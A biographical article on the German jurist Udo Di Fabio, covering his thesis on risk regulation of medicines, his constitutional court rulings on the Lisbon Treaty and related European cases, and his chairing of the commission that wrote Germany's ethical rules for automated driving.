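# Udo Di Fabio: career as judge, law professor and chair of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving

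## From municipal official to law professor, 1970–1999

Udo Di Fabio (born 1954) is a German scholar of public law, the law of the state and its dealings with citizens. He sat on the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe from 1999 to 2011 and has held a chair at the University of Bonn since 2003. Readers interested in AI rules mostly come across him as chair of the commission that wrote Germany's ethical rules for automated driving, a role the federal transport minister gave him in 2016. By then he had worked for decades on the related problem of how a state should license a product or technology whose dangers nobody fully knows yet.

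### Town hall, university, courtroom

Di Fabio comes from Walsum, a town on the Rhine that became part of Duisburg in 1975. This is why some biographies give Duisburg as his birthplace while others, such as the speaker's profile in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *18th Karlsruhe Dialogues*, give Walsum.

In 1970, aged about sixteen, Di Fabio went to work for the nearby town of Dinslaken. His official curriculum vitae at the University of Bonn lists him there until 1980 as a middle-grade civil servant. The middle grade, the second lowest of four in Germany, covers clerical and routine administrative work and is open to people without the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university. He earned his Abitur while in the job, through schools for adults who had left education early, then studied law at Bochum and social sciences at Duisburg. He passed his first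 law examination in 1982, only two years after leaving the town's service, so he probably did a good part of the law course while still working there.

German law students work towards two state examinations, the first at the end of their university course and the second after a traineeship of two years or more in courts, public authorities and law firms. Anyone who passes the second may become a judge, prosecutor or attorney, so new judges often start soon after the examination, without years of legal practice. Di Fabio took the first examination at Hamm in 1982 and the second at Düsseldorf in 1985, and became a judge at the Duisburg Social Court that year.

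Social courts hear disputes over pensions, health insurance, unemployment benefit and other social security. The one in Duisburg is a court of first instance, where a professional judge sits with two lay judges. Di Fabio left the Duisburg court in 1986. His CV gives only the years, so he may have served anywhere from a few months to just under two years. A new German judge normally spends at least three years on probation before a lifetime appointment. KIT's profile describes him as "embarking on a career as a judge" at this point, which somewhat overstates the significance of such a short post.

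### Two doctorates

From 1986 he worked at Bonn's Institute of Public Law, first as a research associate and from 1990 as an assistant. Unlike practising lawyers, future law professors in Germany need a doctorate and, traditionally, the habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that requires a second major thesis. Before becoming a professor, Di Fabio also earned a doctorate in another discipline.

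The first thesis, which earned him his law doctorate at Bonn in 1987, concerns legal protection in parliamentary inquiries. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, can set up committees of inquiry that summon witnesses and demand documents, using many of the powers of a criminal court. Such a committee may investigate a minister, but its inquiries also draw in private people and companies. Article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, allows anyone whose rights a public authority violates to go to court, but Article 44 bars courts from reviewing the resolutions of a committee of inquiry. How much protection a witness or company has depends on how one reads the two articles together. The Bundestag gave the thesis its prize for young academics and writers in 1989. Di Fabio returned to the subject in 1995 with a note on a Bavarian constitutional ruling about the fundamental rights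 of people under inquiry, one of several hundred items in the University of Bonn's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), the list of his publications.

Di Fabio received his second doctorate, in social sciences, at Duisburg in 1990. The book version, *Offener Diskurs und geschlossene Systeme* ("Open discourse and closed systems"), compares two accounts of how the individual relates to society. One is discourse theory, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion, so validity depends on people giving and demanding reasons. The other is systems theory, above all that of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In Luhmann's theory, society consists of communications, and people are part of its surroundings. Law, science and the economy are each "closed" because they handle events only in their own terms. Even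 a good moral complaint, for example, has no effect in court until someone turns it into a legal claim. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the first puts the individual at the centre, while the second puts the individual outside society. Some biographical summaries list Luhmann as Di Fabio's adviser, but the University of Bonn CV names no adviser for either doctorate.

### The habilitation: deciding under uncertainty

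Di Fabio submitted his habilitation thesis to the Bonn faculty in the winter of 1992/93. He published it in 1994 as *Risikoentscheidungen im Rechtsstaat* (roughly, "Risk decisions in a state under the rule of law"), a book of about 500 pages. In the preface he calls Fritz Ossenbühl, a Bonn professor of public law, his teacher.

Di Fabio starts from the old law of police powers. In the Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, the Prussian Higher Administrative Court refused to apply a Berlin police order that limited the height of buildings to protect the view of a monument. The court held that the police were there to avert dangers, and that a spoilt view was not a danger. Later lawyers built a system on that idea. A danger exists when experience shows that harm is likely enough. Officials may intervene only if there is a danger, and a court can check their judgment afterwards.

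In Di Fabio's account, legislators had by the early 1990s begun to intervene earlier, in areas where nobody has enough experience to say how likely harm is. His examples are nuclear power, genetic engineering, chemicals and pesticides. A nuclear regulator, for instance, cannot wait for a run of accidents and has to work from theoretical models. He argues that a state that reduces risks in advance differs in more than degree from one that averts recognisable dangers. He calls this reduction of risks "risk administration" (*Risikoverwaltung*), a term that a few others had used but not, he notes, as a systematic concept. One section draws on the sociology from his Duisburg years and treats "danger" and "risk" as two ways of attributing harm, a distinction familiar from Luhmann. People speak of danger when they attribute a possible loss to outside events, and of risk when they attribute it to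 a decision.

He chose the monitoring of medicines as his main example. The German market was worth about 30 billion marks a year, legal scholars had neglected it, and since 1978 the state had controlled it almost completely. He also liked that medicines law, unlike environmental law, belongs to the traditional field of averting dangers, which makes breaks with tradition easier to see.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new painkiller. Under the old police model, an official could stop it only by showing that it probably does harm, and by then patients would already have taken it. This had happened in West Germany with Contergan, the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960. The Medicines Act of 1976 therefore required approval before sale. Probable harm does not work as the legal test for approval either, since nearly every effective drug harms somebody. Under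 the Act, officials have to ask whether there is a reasoned suspicion that the drug, used as directed, has harmful effects beyond what medical science considers acceptable. According to Köck's *Risikoverwaltung und Risikoverwaltungsrecht* (2003), solid indications are enough for such a suspicion, which need not be scientifically confirmed. To judge whether the harm is acceptable, officials must weigh it against the therapeutic benefit and compare the drug with others for the same illness, so a side effect that rules out a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug.

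The company has to produce most of the evidence. It submits laboratory tests, toxicology and clinical trials together with expert reports, and the authority, which in Di Fabio's day was the Federal Health Office, mainly reviews the file. The office also had to consult a commission of outside experts before deciding, and as Köck describes the rules, the authority may depart from the commission's view only if it gives reasons. Di Fabio saw a problem in this because, he wrote, career officials formally made the decision but outside experts often made it in practice, as parliament had frequently intended. A commission's membership therefore matters a good deal, and he devotes a separate section to how it affects the weighing of risks.

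Clinical trials cover few patients, so rare side effects appear only once thousands of people take the drug. Approval is therefore provisional, and the authority can later add conditions, suspend it or withdraw it. Doctors and companies report suspected side effects to a central register, and a graduated procedure with two alert levels governs the response. At the second level, the authority holds special sessions on the suspicion, and Di Fabio discusses whether outside specialists should be admitted to them. He also examines rapid warnings to doctors, which are not binding but may cause the manufacturer's sales to collapse. He treats these warnings as a form of state action with its own legal limits, including proportionality and a duty to investigate carefully first.

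Another chapter deals with trials on human beings, which serve future patients while the participants carry the risk. Medical ethics boards reviewed the plans for these trials, and Di Fabio found the boards' legal position uncertain. He asked whether the state's constitutional duty to protect life and health obliged parliament to set up a proper system of supervision.

The hardest question in the book is how closely courts should review these decisions. A German administrative court normally decides for itself whether a statutory condition, such as an "acceptable" side effect, is met. In some fields the courts grant officials a margin of assessment and check only whether they followed the procedure, got the facts right and avoided arbitrary judgments. In its Wyhl ruling of 1985, on a nuclear plant, the Federal Administrative Court went further and accepted certain official guidelines as binding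 on the courts. Di Fabio gives reasons for a margin in medicines law too. The decisions depend on science, and the statute gives expert commissions a role in them. But he argues that an authority with more freedom also takes on heavier duties of procedure and justification. This seems the most useful idea in the thesis, because a court can check whether the authority met those duties even when the judges cannot settle the science.

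Di Fabio cites scholars who did not share this premise. Some thought administrative law had focused too much on limiting the state, when its first job was to protect people's lives and health, and another thought law was nearly obsolete in environmental matters. He worried, by contrast, that if parliament only names goals and leaves the content to officials and experts, citizens have little to hold the state to. The book's central question is whether administrative law can still protect citizens in this way while it deals with risks.

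Later writers took up the concept, with reservations. Köck cites the thesis as the fundamental work on how risk administration differs from ordinary intervention, but adds that the concept had still not become a fixed term. He also reports that German administrative courts continued to review the weighing of risk and benefit in full, so the argument for a margin had not prevailed for medicines by 2003. He raises the general objection that too much precaution creates risks of its own, for instance when patients wait longer for a drug that would have helped them. Jaeckel's *Gefahrenabwehrrecht und Risikodogmatik* (2010), another habilitation thesis on the law of danger and risk, devoted a section to Di Fabio's analysis sixteen years after his book appeared.

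### Professor in Münster, Trier and Munich

In 1993, almost immediately after his habilitation, Di Fabio became a C3 professor of public law at Münster. C3 was the second-highest grade on the "C" scale by which German universities then paid professors. A few months later, seven years after leaving the social court, he moved to Trier as a professor at C4, the top grade, which usually came with a full chair.

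At Trier he directed the university's institute for environmental and technology law from 1994 to 1997. His publications from these years, as listed by the University of Bonn, apply the questions of his thesis to other products. With Ossenbühl he wrote a book on the legal control of mobile phone masts (1995), and in the same year an article on the unknown health risks of electromagnetic fields. Here too the authorities had to deal with a widespread technology that was suspected of causing harm, and little was known for certain.

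His 1996 book on product harmonisation deals with technical standards and self-monitoring by industry. Since 1985 the European Community had increasingly confined its product laws to basic safety requirements and left the technical detail to private standards bodies, in which companies are strongly represented. For many products the manufacturer then declares that its own goods comply. This makes trade easier and spares parliaments work for which they lack the expertise. It also means that the firms under supervision help to write the rules and check their own compliance, which is a sharper form of the problem with the medicines commissions. Di Fabio also presented a paper on administration between self-regulation and state control to the association of German professors of public law. Köck cites it for the observation that the state now leaves much of the investigating to those it supervises.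 In a 1997 article on voluntary commitments by industry, Di Fabio described them as crossing the border between freedom and coercion, which fits the many cases in which companies promise something because a minister has threatened a law.

In 1997 he moved to Munich, to another C4 chair, in public law and constitutional history. In 1999, after a new federal government had announced that it would end nuclear power, he published a book on the European and constitutional requirements for such an exit. Also in 1999, he published an article on the exit's legal limits in *atw*, a nuclear energy journal. He still held the Munich chair when he became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court on 16 December 1999.

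## Judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, 1999–2011

The Federal Constitutional Court decides whether acts of the German state comply with the Basic Law, and it can annul statutes that do not. It has two panels, called senates, of eight judges each. Di Fabio sat in the Second Senate, which handles most disputes between state bodies and most cases on European and international law.

### How judges reach the court and share its work

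The Bundestag elects half of the judges, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the sixteen federal states, elects the other half. In both chambers a candidate needs a two-thirds majority, so the parties agree on a name beforehand. By custom, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats each proposed four judges per senate and could veto each other's candidates (Kranenpohl 2011, *Bewährt oder reformbedürftig*). Until 2015, a committee of twelve members sworn to secrecy voted on the Bundestag's behalf; since then, the whole chamber has voted on the committee's proposal. Judges serve for twelve years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first, and cannot be re-elected.

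Di Fabio succeeded Paul Kirchhof, the reporting judge in the court's 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty. There are no official candidates for the court, so there is little public record of his nomination. He is generally considered the Christian Democrats' choice. The Bundesrat elected him and, in 2011, his successor, Peter Müller.

A nomination is a poor guide to how a judge will vote. Kranenpohl interviewed thirty serving and former judges, who told him that the court rarely divides along party lines. One recalled a newspaper reporter who used to guess from the published vote which judges had been in the minority, and was nearly always wrong. Kranenpohl concedes that the judges have some reason to defend the system that gave them their posts.

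Each case goes to a reporting judge according to subject. This judge studies the file and the literature, writes a long memorandum for the other seven judges and usually proposes a solution. The senate then deliberates in secret and votes. The reporting judge drafts the decision, and the senate goes through the draft together before the judges sign it. The reporting judge therefore has considerable influence over which questions the senate discusses and how the decision is worded, but he has only one vote. He needs at least four colleagues to agree with him to find a breach of the Basic Law, because a four-to-four tie counts as no breach. Judges who lose the vote may publish a signed dissent.

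The law bars the court's judges from any other profession except teaching law at a German university, and their work at the court takes priority over teaching. Di Fabio could therefore keep his Munich chair while he was a judge, and exchange it for one in Bonn in 2003. In June 2009, about a week before the court ruled on the Lisbon Treaty, a Bonn law students' journal asked him whether the judgment would please or sadden the friends of Europe. In Schadrowski's *Interview mit Prof. Dr. Dr. Di Fabio* (2009), he did not reveal the outcome, and replied that thinking in terms of friend and foe was out of place in such complicated questions.

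His department covered European law, international law and parliamentary law, the subject of his first doctorate. The University of Bonn lists him as reporting judge in a case on the opposition's rights in an inquiry into party donations, and in another on whether an inquiry into visas had to continue despite an upcoming early election. Other cases on the list concern the dissolution of the Bundestag in 2005 and the use of German reconnaissance aircraft in Afghanistan.

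### The Lisbon Treaty judgment

The member states of the European Union signed the Treaty of Lisbon in December 2007, after French and Dutch voters had rejected a more ambitious constitutional treaty. It gave the Union new powers, including in criminal justice, and extended majority voting among the governments. Both German chambers approved it by large majorities. Several opponents then went to court. *Den nationalen Verfassungsorganen obliegt eine besondere Verantwortung* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2009) lists the Left party's parliamentary group, the Bavarian conservative Peter Gauweiler and Franz Ludwig Graf von Stauffenberg among them. Fifty-three members of the Bundestag filed another complaint.

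Their main argument relied on Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to vote in Bundestag elections. They said this right becomes meaningless if so many decisions move to the EU that the elected parliament has little left to decide. The court had accepted this line of argument in 1993. In practice, it lets any German voter bring an EU treaty before the court, because it treats a question about the structure of the state as a matter of individual rights.

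The senate heard the case over two days in February 2009 and gave judgment on 30 June. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release that day, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the judges agreed unanimously on the result and split seven to one on the reasoning. No judge published a dissent, so the eighth judge's objection is unknown.

The senate upheld the treaty because it considered the Union still not a state. It called the Union a *Staatenverbund*, a lasting association of states that remain sovereign. Such an association has only the powers that its members confer on it by treaty, and a member can leave. The senate found that the European Parliament could not give a state-like Union enough democratic legitimacy. Small countries have more seats relative to their population, so a German member represented around 860,000 people and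 a Maltese member fewer than 70,000. But an association of states can draw most of its democratic legitimacy from national parliaments, with the European Parliament as a supplement. The senate held that Germans would have to adopt a new constitution to join a European federal state.

The senate rejected the accompanying German statute, which governed what the Bundestag and the Bundesrat do when the Union changes its own rules without a new treaty, as the Lisbon Treaty permits in several places. For example, the treaty's general "bridging clause" lets the heads of government decide unanimously to move tax harmonisation from unanimity to majority voting, unless a national parliament objects within six months. If the Bundestag did nothing, Germany would permanently lose its veto without any German law having approved the loss. The senate held that parliament's silence was not enough and that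 the German representative may agree to such a switch only after parliament has passed a law. The same applies to the "flexibility clause", which lets the Union act towards its goals where the treaties give it no specific power. For bridging clauses limited to subjects that the treaty already defines, a vote of approval is enough in most cases.

Germany could not deposit its ratification until parliament had rewritten the statute. Parliament rewrote it within weeks, Germany ratified on 25 September, and the treaty came into force on 1 December 2009.

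The most disputed part of the judgment had no bearing on this outcome. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), the official English text, the senate first says that no fixed number or type of powers must stay with the states. It then requires that they keep enough room to shape economic, cultural and social life, and it picks out five areas as particularly sensitive:

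- criminal law and criminal procedure;
- the use of force, by the police at home and by the armed forces abroad;
- basic decisions on taxes and public spending, including borrowing;
- social policy;
- matters of special cultural weight, such as family law, schools and religious communities.

The limits vary in strictness. The senate treated one as absolute: German soldiers may go abroad only with the Bundestag's consent. It still allowed joint European staffs and joint weapons procurement. It held that the Bundestag must itself answer to voters for the total burden on citizens and for essential spending, but that European commitments that merely affect the budget are acceptable. In criminal law the Union may act on certain cross-border matters, but the senate wanted its powers there read narrowly. The reasons also differ; for crime and schools, the senate relied on the idea that people argue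 about such things in their own language and from their own history.

The senate also reserved two kinds of review for itself. In ultra vires review, the court examines whether EU bodies have exceeded the powers the member states gave them. In identity review, it examines whether an EU act touches the core of the Basic Law, above all human dignity and democracy, which Article 79 protects even from constitutional amendment. An EU act that fails either review does not apply in Germany. The European Court of Justice in Luxembourg regards itself as the only court that may invalidate EU law, so the two courts were bound to disagree about which had final authority. The senate held that EU law applies in Germany only because a German statute says so, and that this statute cannot permit more than the Basic Law does.

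### The criticism, and Di Fabio's reply

Some of the press was delighted with the Lisbon judgment. *Zwischen Integrationsverantwortung und Identitätskontrolle* begins with the journalist Heribert Prantl, who called it a great moment for Europe. Academic lawyers were less enthusiastic. Christian Tomuschat, who had represented the federal government in the case, wrote in *The Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* that the court had not felt bound by any doctrine of judicial self-restraint. According to *Deutschland in der Europäischen Union*, the judgment shows a deep mistrust of the elected legislature, even when two thirds of its members agree.

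The most detailed attack came from Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*. They looked for a theory behind the five sensitive areas and found none. They thought the senate was plainly wrong to claim that states had always performed these tasks. The 1648 treaties of Westphalia, a standard starting point for modern sovereignty, restricted what rulers could do about religion. The list also omits currency, a classic attribute of the state, and private law, although a common civil code was a great project of the new German nation state. Halberstam and Möllers noticed that the areas match the subjects of the bridging clauses at issue, and concluded that the senate had taken what European integration had so far left to the member states and declared it essential.

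They also objected to the treatment of the European Parliament. The senate had said that the Parliament's seats follow nationality, but an Italian who lives in Lithuania votes for Lithuania's members. And if unequal representation disqualifies a chamber, the United States Senate would not count as democratic either. They argued that the judgment puts the Union in a "double bind". The Union is not democratic enough for more powers, but if its parliament became strong enough to fix this, the Union would start to look like the federal state that the Basic Law forbids.

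Their objection to the ruling on the statute seems weaker. Article 23 of the Basic Law already regulates how the Bundestag takes part in EU affairs, and they read it as allowing parliament to bind the government without obliging it to. But the article only requires the government to take the Bundestag's position into account, which is less than a binding instruction. Their objection about the treaty's "emergency brake", which lets a government halt certain criminal law proposals, is stronger. The senate allowed the German representative to use it only on parliament's instruction. If the Bundestag is deadlocked, the representative cannot use the brake and the European measure goes ahead, which is presumably the opposite of what the judges wanted.

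Di Fabio's term ended on 19 December 2011, and *Der Spiegel* published an interview with him a few days later. In the English version, *Interview with Ex-German High Court Justice* (2011), the interviewer introduced him as the Lisbon decision's author and asked whether politicians in Berlin would be relieved to see him go. He answered that a senate decides collectively: "You shouldn't overestimate the power of a single judge." He denied that the court stood in the way of integration and said that in many respects it had strengthened Germany's position. When the interviewer reminded him that the court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, had recently called the scope of the Basic Law largely exhausted, Di Fabio replied that such remarks concerned sweeping transfers of power that nobody was currently debating.

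When asked whether the Lisbon judgment had nonetheless set strict limits, Di Fabio said that it "pinpoints the sensitive areas, such as budgetary autonomy", as reproduced on the blog MishTalk. This answers the critics only in part, because budgets are the easiest item on the list to defend: people who pay taxes should be able to vote out those who set them. That argument does not apply to family law or schools, and he did not supply the missing theory for those.

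In the same interview he called the pursuit of a United States of Europe a mistake. This was his own opinion, as the senate had held only that Germany could not join a European federal state under the present Basic Law. He had expressed his scepticism earlier that year in *Europa in der Krise* (Di Fabio, 2011), where he likened the great constitutional leap that some demanded to a Rütli oath, the legendary founding pact of Switzerland, sworn this time by well-informed elites.

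### Extradition, age discrimination and the euro

Before the Lisbon case, Di Fabio was reporting judge in another major European case, in which the senate declared Germany's European Arrest Warrant Act void in July 2005. The act implemented an EU decision under which member states hand over suspects to one another with few formalities. Spain wanted a German-Syrian businessman it suspected of supporting al-Qaeda. Article 16 of the Basic Law protects Germans from extradition but allows an exception for EU countries as long as the rule of law is secure. The senate held that parliament should have used the latitude the EU decision left it, for instance to protect Germans accused of acts committed mainly in Germany. The act also gave suspects no way to challenge in court the final approval of their extradition, contrary to Article 19. The ruling left the EU decision itself in force. Three of the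 eight judges wrote separate opinions. Parliament passed a new act in 2006.

Honeywell, decided in July 2010, was the first real test of the ultra vires review announced in the Lisbon judgment. A German statute had let employers hire people over 52 on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason. The European Court of Justice found this discriminatory, and derived the ban on age discrimination from a general principle of EU law that many lawyers thought it had invented. Honeywell, which had lost a case against an employee as a result, asked the senate to declare the European ruling ultra vires. The senate refused, holding that a breach must be obvious and significantly shift the balance of powers between the Union and its members, and that the European Court must first have had a chance to rule on the question. It also allowed that court some margin for error. Judge Herbert Landau dissented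 and accused the majority of abandoning what the senate had agreed in the Lisbon case. Di Fabio prepared this decision as well, which counts against the view that he was the court's leading Eurosceptic.

The last of these cases came in September 2011, when the senate upheld German aid to Greece and the guarantees for the euro rescue fund, which together came to about 170 billion euros, more than half of a year's federal budget. The senate left it largely to parliament to judge whether the country could afford this. But it ruled that the Bundestag must approve each large payment itself and may not agree to a permanent mechanism that makes Germany liable for other states' decisions without a limit the Bundestag controls. The statute required the government only to seek agreement with the budget committee, which the senate read as a duty to obtain the committee's consent beforehand. In a lecture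 in Madrid the following February, Di Fabio (2012) used the court's response to the debt crisis to show that the limits to integration come from the ratified treaties as well as from the Basic Law.

### What the court has made of these doctrines since

For several years after Di Fabio left, the senate threatened to act more often than it did. In 2014 it referred questions to the European Court of Justice for the first time. They concerned the European Central Bank's promise to buy the bonds of troubled euro countries if necessary, which the senate accepted with conditions in 2016. Identity review had its first practical effect in December 2015, when the senate stopped an extradition to Italy. An Italian court had convicted the man in his absence, and he was not certain to get a full new hearing.

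On 5 May 2020, the senate broke openly with the European Court. The European Central Bank (ECB) had by then bought more than two trillion euros of government bonds under a programme the European Court had approved. By seven votes to one, the senate found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the side effects, for example on savers and house prices, against its aims. It also found the European Court's review of this point so lenient as to be incomprehensible, and declared both the purchases and the European Court's ruling ultra vires. The Bundesbank had to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate. The ECB provided documents, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

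Eurozine's *If we want to do things differently we must ask the citizens* describes this as the first open conflict between the two courts, and reports the criticism that the ruling made it easier for governments to resist the EU's standards on the rule of law. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Honeywell, because it showed little of the tolerance for error that the senate had promised in 2010.

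The senate has been more cautious since. In December 2022 it upheld German participation in the Union's pandemic recovery fund, for which the Union borrowed up to 750 billion euros (in 2018 prices). It doubted the legal basis but found no obvious breach. Peter Müller, who had taken Di Fabio's seat, dissented. In September 2025 the senate declined to declare ultra vires a European ruling on when church employers may require staff to be church members, although it found that the German labour court had given the churches' autonomy too little weight. The court has so far blocked no EU treaty because of the five sensitive areas. The double bind that Halberstam and Möllers described has therefore held the Union back less than they feared, though no treaty reform on the scale of Lisbon has tested it.

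### The headscarf dissent

The senate made all these decisions as a body, and because its deliberations are secret, Di Fabio's part in them is not known. A dissent he signed in September 2003 is better evidence of his own views. The case concerned Fereshta Ludin, a Muslim teacher who had applied for a post in the schools of Baden-Württemberg. The authorities rejected her because she intended to wear a headscarf in class. The senate ruled in her favour by five votes to three. The majority held that a ban restricts religious freedom, that the state had no statute specific enough to support one, and that its parliament would have to decide after a public debate.

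Di Fabio dissented with Hans-Joachim Jentsch and Rudolf Mellinghoff. They argued that a teacher who becomes a civil servant has chosen to stand on the side of the state, and cannot claim religious freedom in the classroom the way a pupil or parent can. In their view, the authorities needed no new statute, because the Basic Law and existing civil service law already imposed duties of neutrality and moderation on civil servants. The three judges also complained that the majority had avoided the main question, whether a teacher's headscarf is compatible with the neutrality of state schools, and had surprised the state with a requirement it had no chance to prepare for.

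In the European cases and in his habilitation thesis, Di Fabio was close to the view that parliament must settle important matters itself. In the headscarf case, he joined the dissenters, who thought a specific statute unnecessary. The two positions are consistent if the case concerned the state's own conduct more than a citizen's freedom, as the dissenters believed, but the judges were divided on that premise. Several states passed bans after 2003, as the majority had invited them to. In 2015 the court's First Senate moved further from the dissent, holding that a general ban is disproportionate unless the headscarf creates a concrete danger to peace at school or to the state's neutrality.

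## Chair of the ethics commission on automated driving, 2016–2017

Alexander Dobrindt, the federal transport minister, appointed Di Fabio to chair the ethics commission in July 2016. Di Fabio was not a specialist in road traffic, but he had long been interested in digital technology. The University of Bonn lists a 1996 chapter by him on the legal framework for new information technology and a 2014 newspaper article on the internet economy.

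### Private power on the internet

In 2016 he published *Grundrechtsgeltung in digitalen Systemen* (roughly, "The validity of fundamental rights in digital systems"), which a library catalogue describes as a 104-page work subtitled "Self-determination and competition on the net". The study was probably commissioned or supported by VG Media, which collected royalties for private broadcasters and press publishers. The subject suited VG Media's interests, as it was in dispute with Google over payment for excerpts from news articles.

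The fundamental rights in Germany's Basic Law bind the state, so a user whose comment Facebook deletes cannot simply invoke freedom of expression against the company. German lawyers partly close this gap by arguing that the state must also protect people's rights against private parties, through its legislation and through the way its courts read contracts. Di Fabio made this argument in *Paternalistisch sind schon die Internetkonzerne unterwegs* (2018), an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. He said the state must at least monitor whether private autonomy, fair competition and diversity of opinion can still develop online. Where a few companies have become dominant, he argued, it must limit their power enough to leave room for competition and freedom of contract.

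Private autonomy here means people's freedom to arrange their own affairs by agreement with others. Di Fabio thought internet users had too little of it. They exchange their data for seemingly free services and know too little about the bargain to negotiate. He wanted companies to disclose more, but he rejected a property right in data, because the value lies in the traces of people's behaviour and no one can separate out a single item to sell. He was also uneasy about politicians who protect citizens in a paternalistic way.

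Di Fabio published two shorter pieces the same year. One is a 66-page journal supplement on ad blockers, which German publishers were fighting in court. The other, "Die algorithmische Person" ("The algorithmic person"), appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 31 May 2016, about two months before his appointment.

### The commission at work

The commission first met on 30 September 2016. According to the Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), its tasks included clarifying how automated vehicles should behave in an accident and possibly developing guidelines for programmers.

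The transport ministry, then known as BMVI, published the final report, *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren*, in 2017. It lists fourteen members, including the chair. Among them were professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a computer scientist, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor general and the heads of the national consumer federation and the ADAC motorists' club. The car industry had two seats, held by Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and law, and Ulrich Eichhorn, who ran research and development for the Volkswagen group.

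Five working groups, each led by a commission member, prepared the material. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the group on unavoidable accidents. The others dealt with data, the interaction of people and machines, technologies beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin, questioned nine outside experts in January 2017, and tried out test vehicles from several manufacturers.

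Di Fabio led none of the working groups. A chair in his position runs the full meetings, looks for wording that everyone can accept and speaks for the body in public. The report does not attribute rules to individual members, so his share in the text is unknown. In the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung interview, he said he had been sceptical at first about such a mixed group. He changed his mind because the technical members could explain what was feasible, which made legal and ethical questions easier to answer.

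Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). acatech is the national academy of engineering, and its president, Henning Kagermann, had been a member of the commission. The law firm Hunton (2017) quotes Di Fabio as describing the report as "initial guidelines" that permit automated transport while respecting safety, human dignity and self-determination.

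### What the rules require

The commission wrote twenty rules, mainly for vehicles at levels 4 and 5 on the industry's scale of automation. At level 4, the driver can hand over all of the driving in certain conditions, such as on particular roads. At level 5, the car drives itself everywhere.

Under rule 2, the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 allows some remaining danger as long as this balance is positive. The test is close to the weighing of benefit and harm in medicines law that Di Fabio had analysed in his habilitation, except that the comparison is with a human driver. The commission left a large gap by not specifying how much safer a system has to be or how anyone would establish this reliably. About 3,200 people died on German roads in 2016, very roughly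 one for every 230 million kilometres driven, so a test fleet would need to drive a great many kilometres before deaths alone could show an improvement.

Rule 7 puts people before animals and property in unavoidable accidents. The commission recognized that following this ranking could sometimes harm more people. For example, a car that hits a tanker lorry to spare a pedestrian may cause a leak that injures many more. It adopted the rule anyway, reasoning that engineers can implement it and that it gives the right result in most cases.

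Rule 8 deals with dilemmas in which a vehicle can spare one person only by harming another. The commission held that no general norm or program can settle such cases in advance in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It reasoned from criminal law, where a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find that he was not to blame, given the pressure and the particular circumstances. A programmer has to decide months or years earlier, without knowing the circumstances.

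Rule 9 forbids choosing between people based on personal features such as age, sex or physical and mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming to reduce the number of people injured. People who help create the risks of mobility may not sacrifice those who do not.

Rules 10 and 11 shift responsibility from the driver to the makers and operators of the systems, and to the authorities that decide on infrastructure and law. Ordinary product liability applies, including a duty to monitor and improve vehicles already sold. The commission compared collision-avoidance software to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that fires wrongly is a legal wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent this. Rule 16 calls for a record of each handover between person and machine to establish who was in control.

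Several rules protect freedom, sometimes at the expense of safety. Under Rule 6, introducing automated cars may be an ethical duty if they prevent harm, but forcing people to use them is questionable because it could degrade a person to a "mere network element". The commission added that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. It took this too far when it wrote that people must remain free to start a car even when overtired. It compared preventing this to a care robot forcing patients to take their medicine. But a patient who refuses medicine mostly risks his own health, while a tired driver also endangers others and can be punished for it under German criminal law.

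### The Aviation Security Act ruling

The commission took its ban on offsetting from a judgment of 15 February 2006 by the Federal Constitutional Court's First Senate, on which Di Fabio did not sit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament had allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court struck down this power. It held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats those passengers as mere objects, violating their human dignity and right to life, even if they would probably have died minutes later.

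BMVI concedes that this position is controversial in constitutional law and ethics. For the ethical doubts, the commission cites Niklas Luhmann, whose sociology Di Fabio had studied for his second doctorate. The commission nevertheless advised parliament to respect the ruling. The cases differ because carmakers are private companies and write their software without knowing whom it will hit. But a public authority has to approve that software, so the state cannot disregard the matter.

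### One pedestrian or two

Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend on a wet street and is too close to three pedestrians to stop. It can hit either the one on the right or the two on the left.

If an automated car were going too fast to avoid hitting either one pedestrian or two, the commission would first ask why it was going so fast. Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise, for instance by making them drive defensively or by using automation only on roads the system can handle. Under rule 7, the car must hit a hedge or an empty parked car instead if one is within reach. Under rule 9, it may not take the pedestrians' ages into account, even if the one is a child and the two are pensioners.

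The commission's view on whether a car may hit one person to save two depended on whether that person was already in danger. If the car is heading for two people and a third is standing safely on the pavement, swerving would sacrifice someone who was not at risk. The commission rejected this because no one has a duty to die for others. But if the car is skidding towards all three and can miss only some of them, the commission thought it defensible to require the option that kills the fewest people. It admitted that it had not finished this discussion satisfactorily or agreed on every point, and called for further research.

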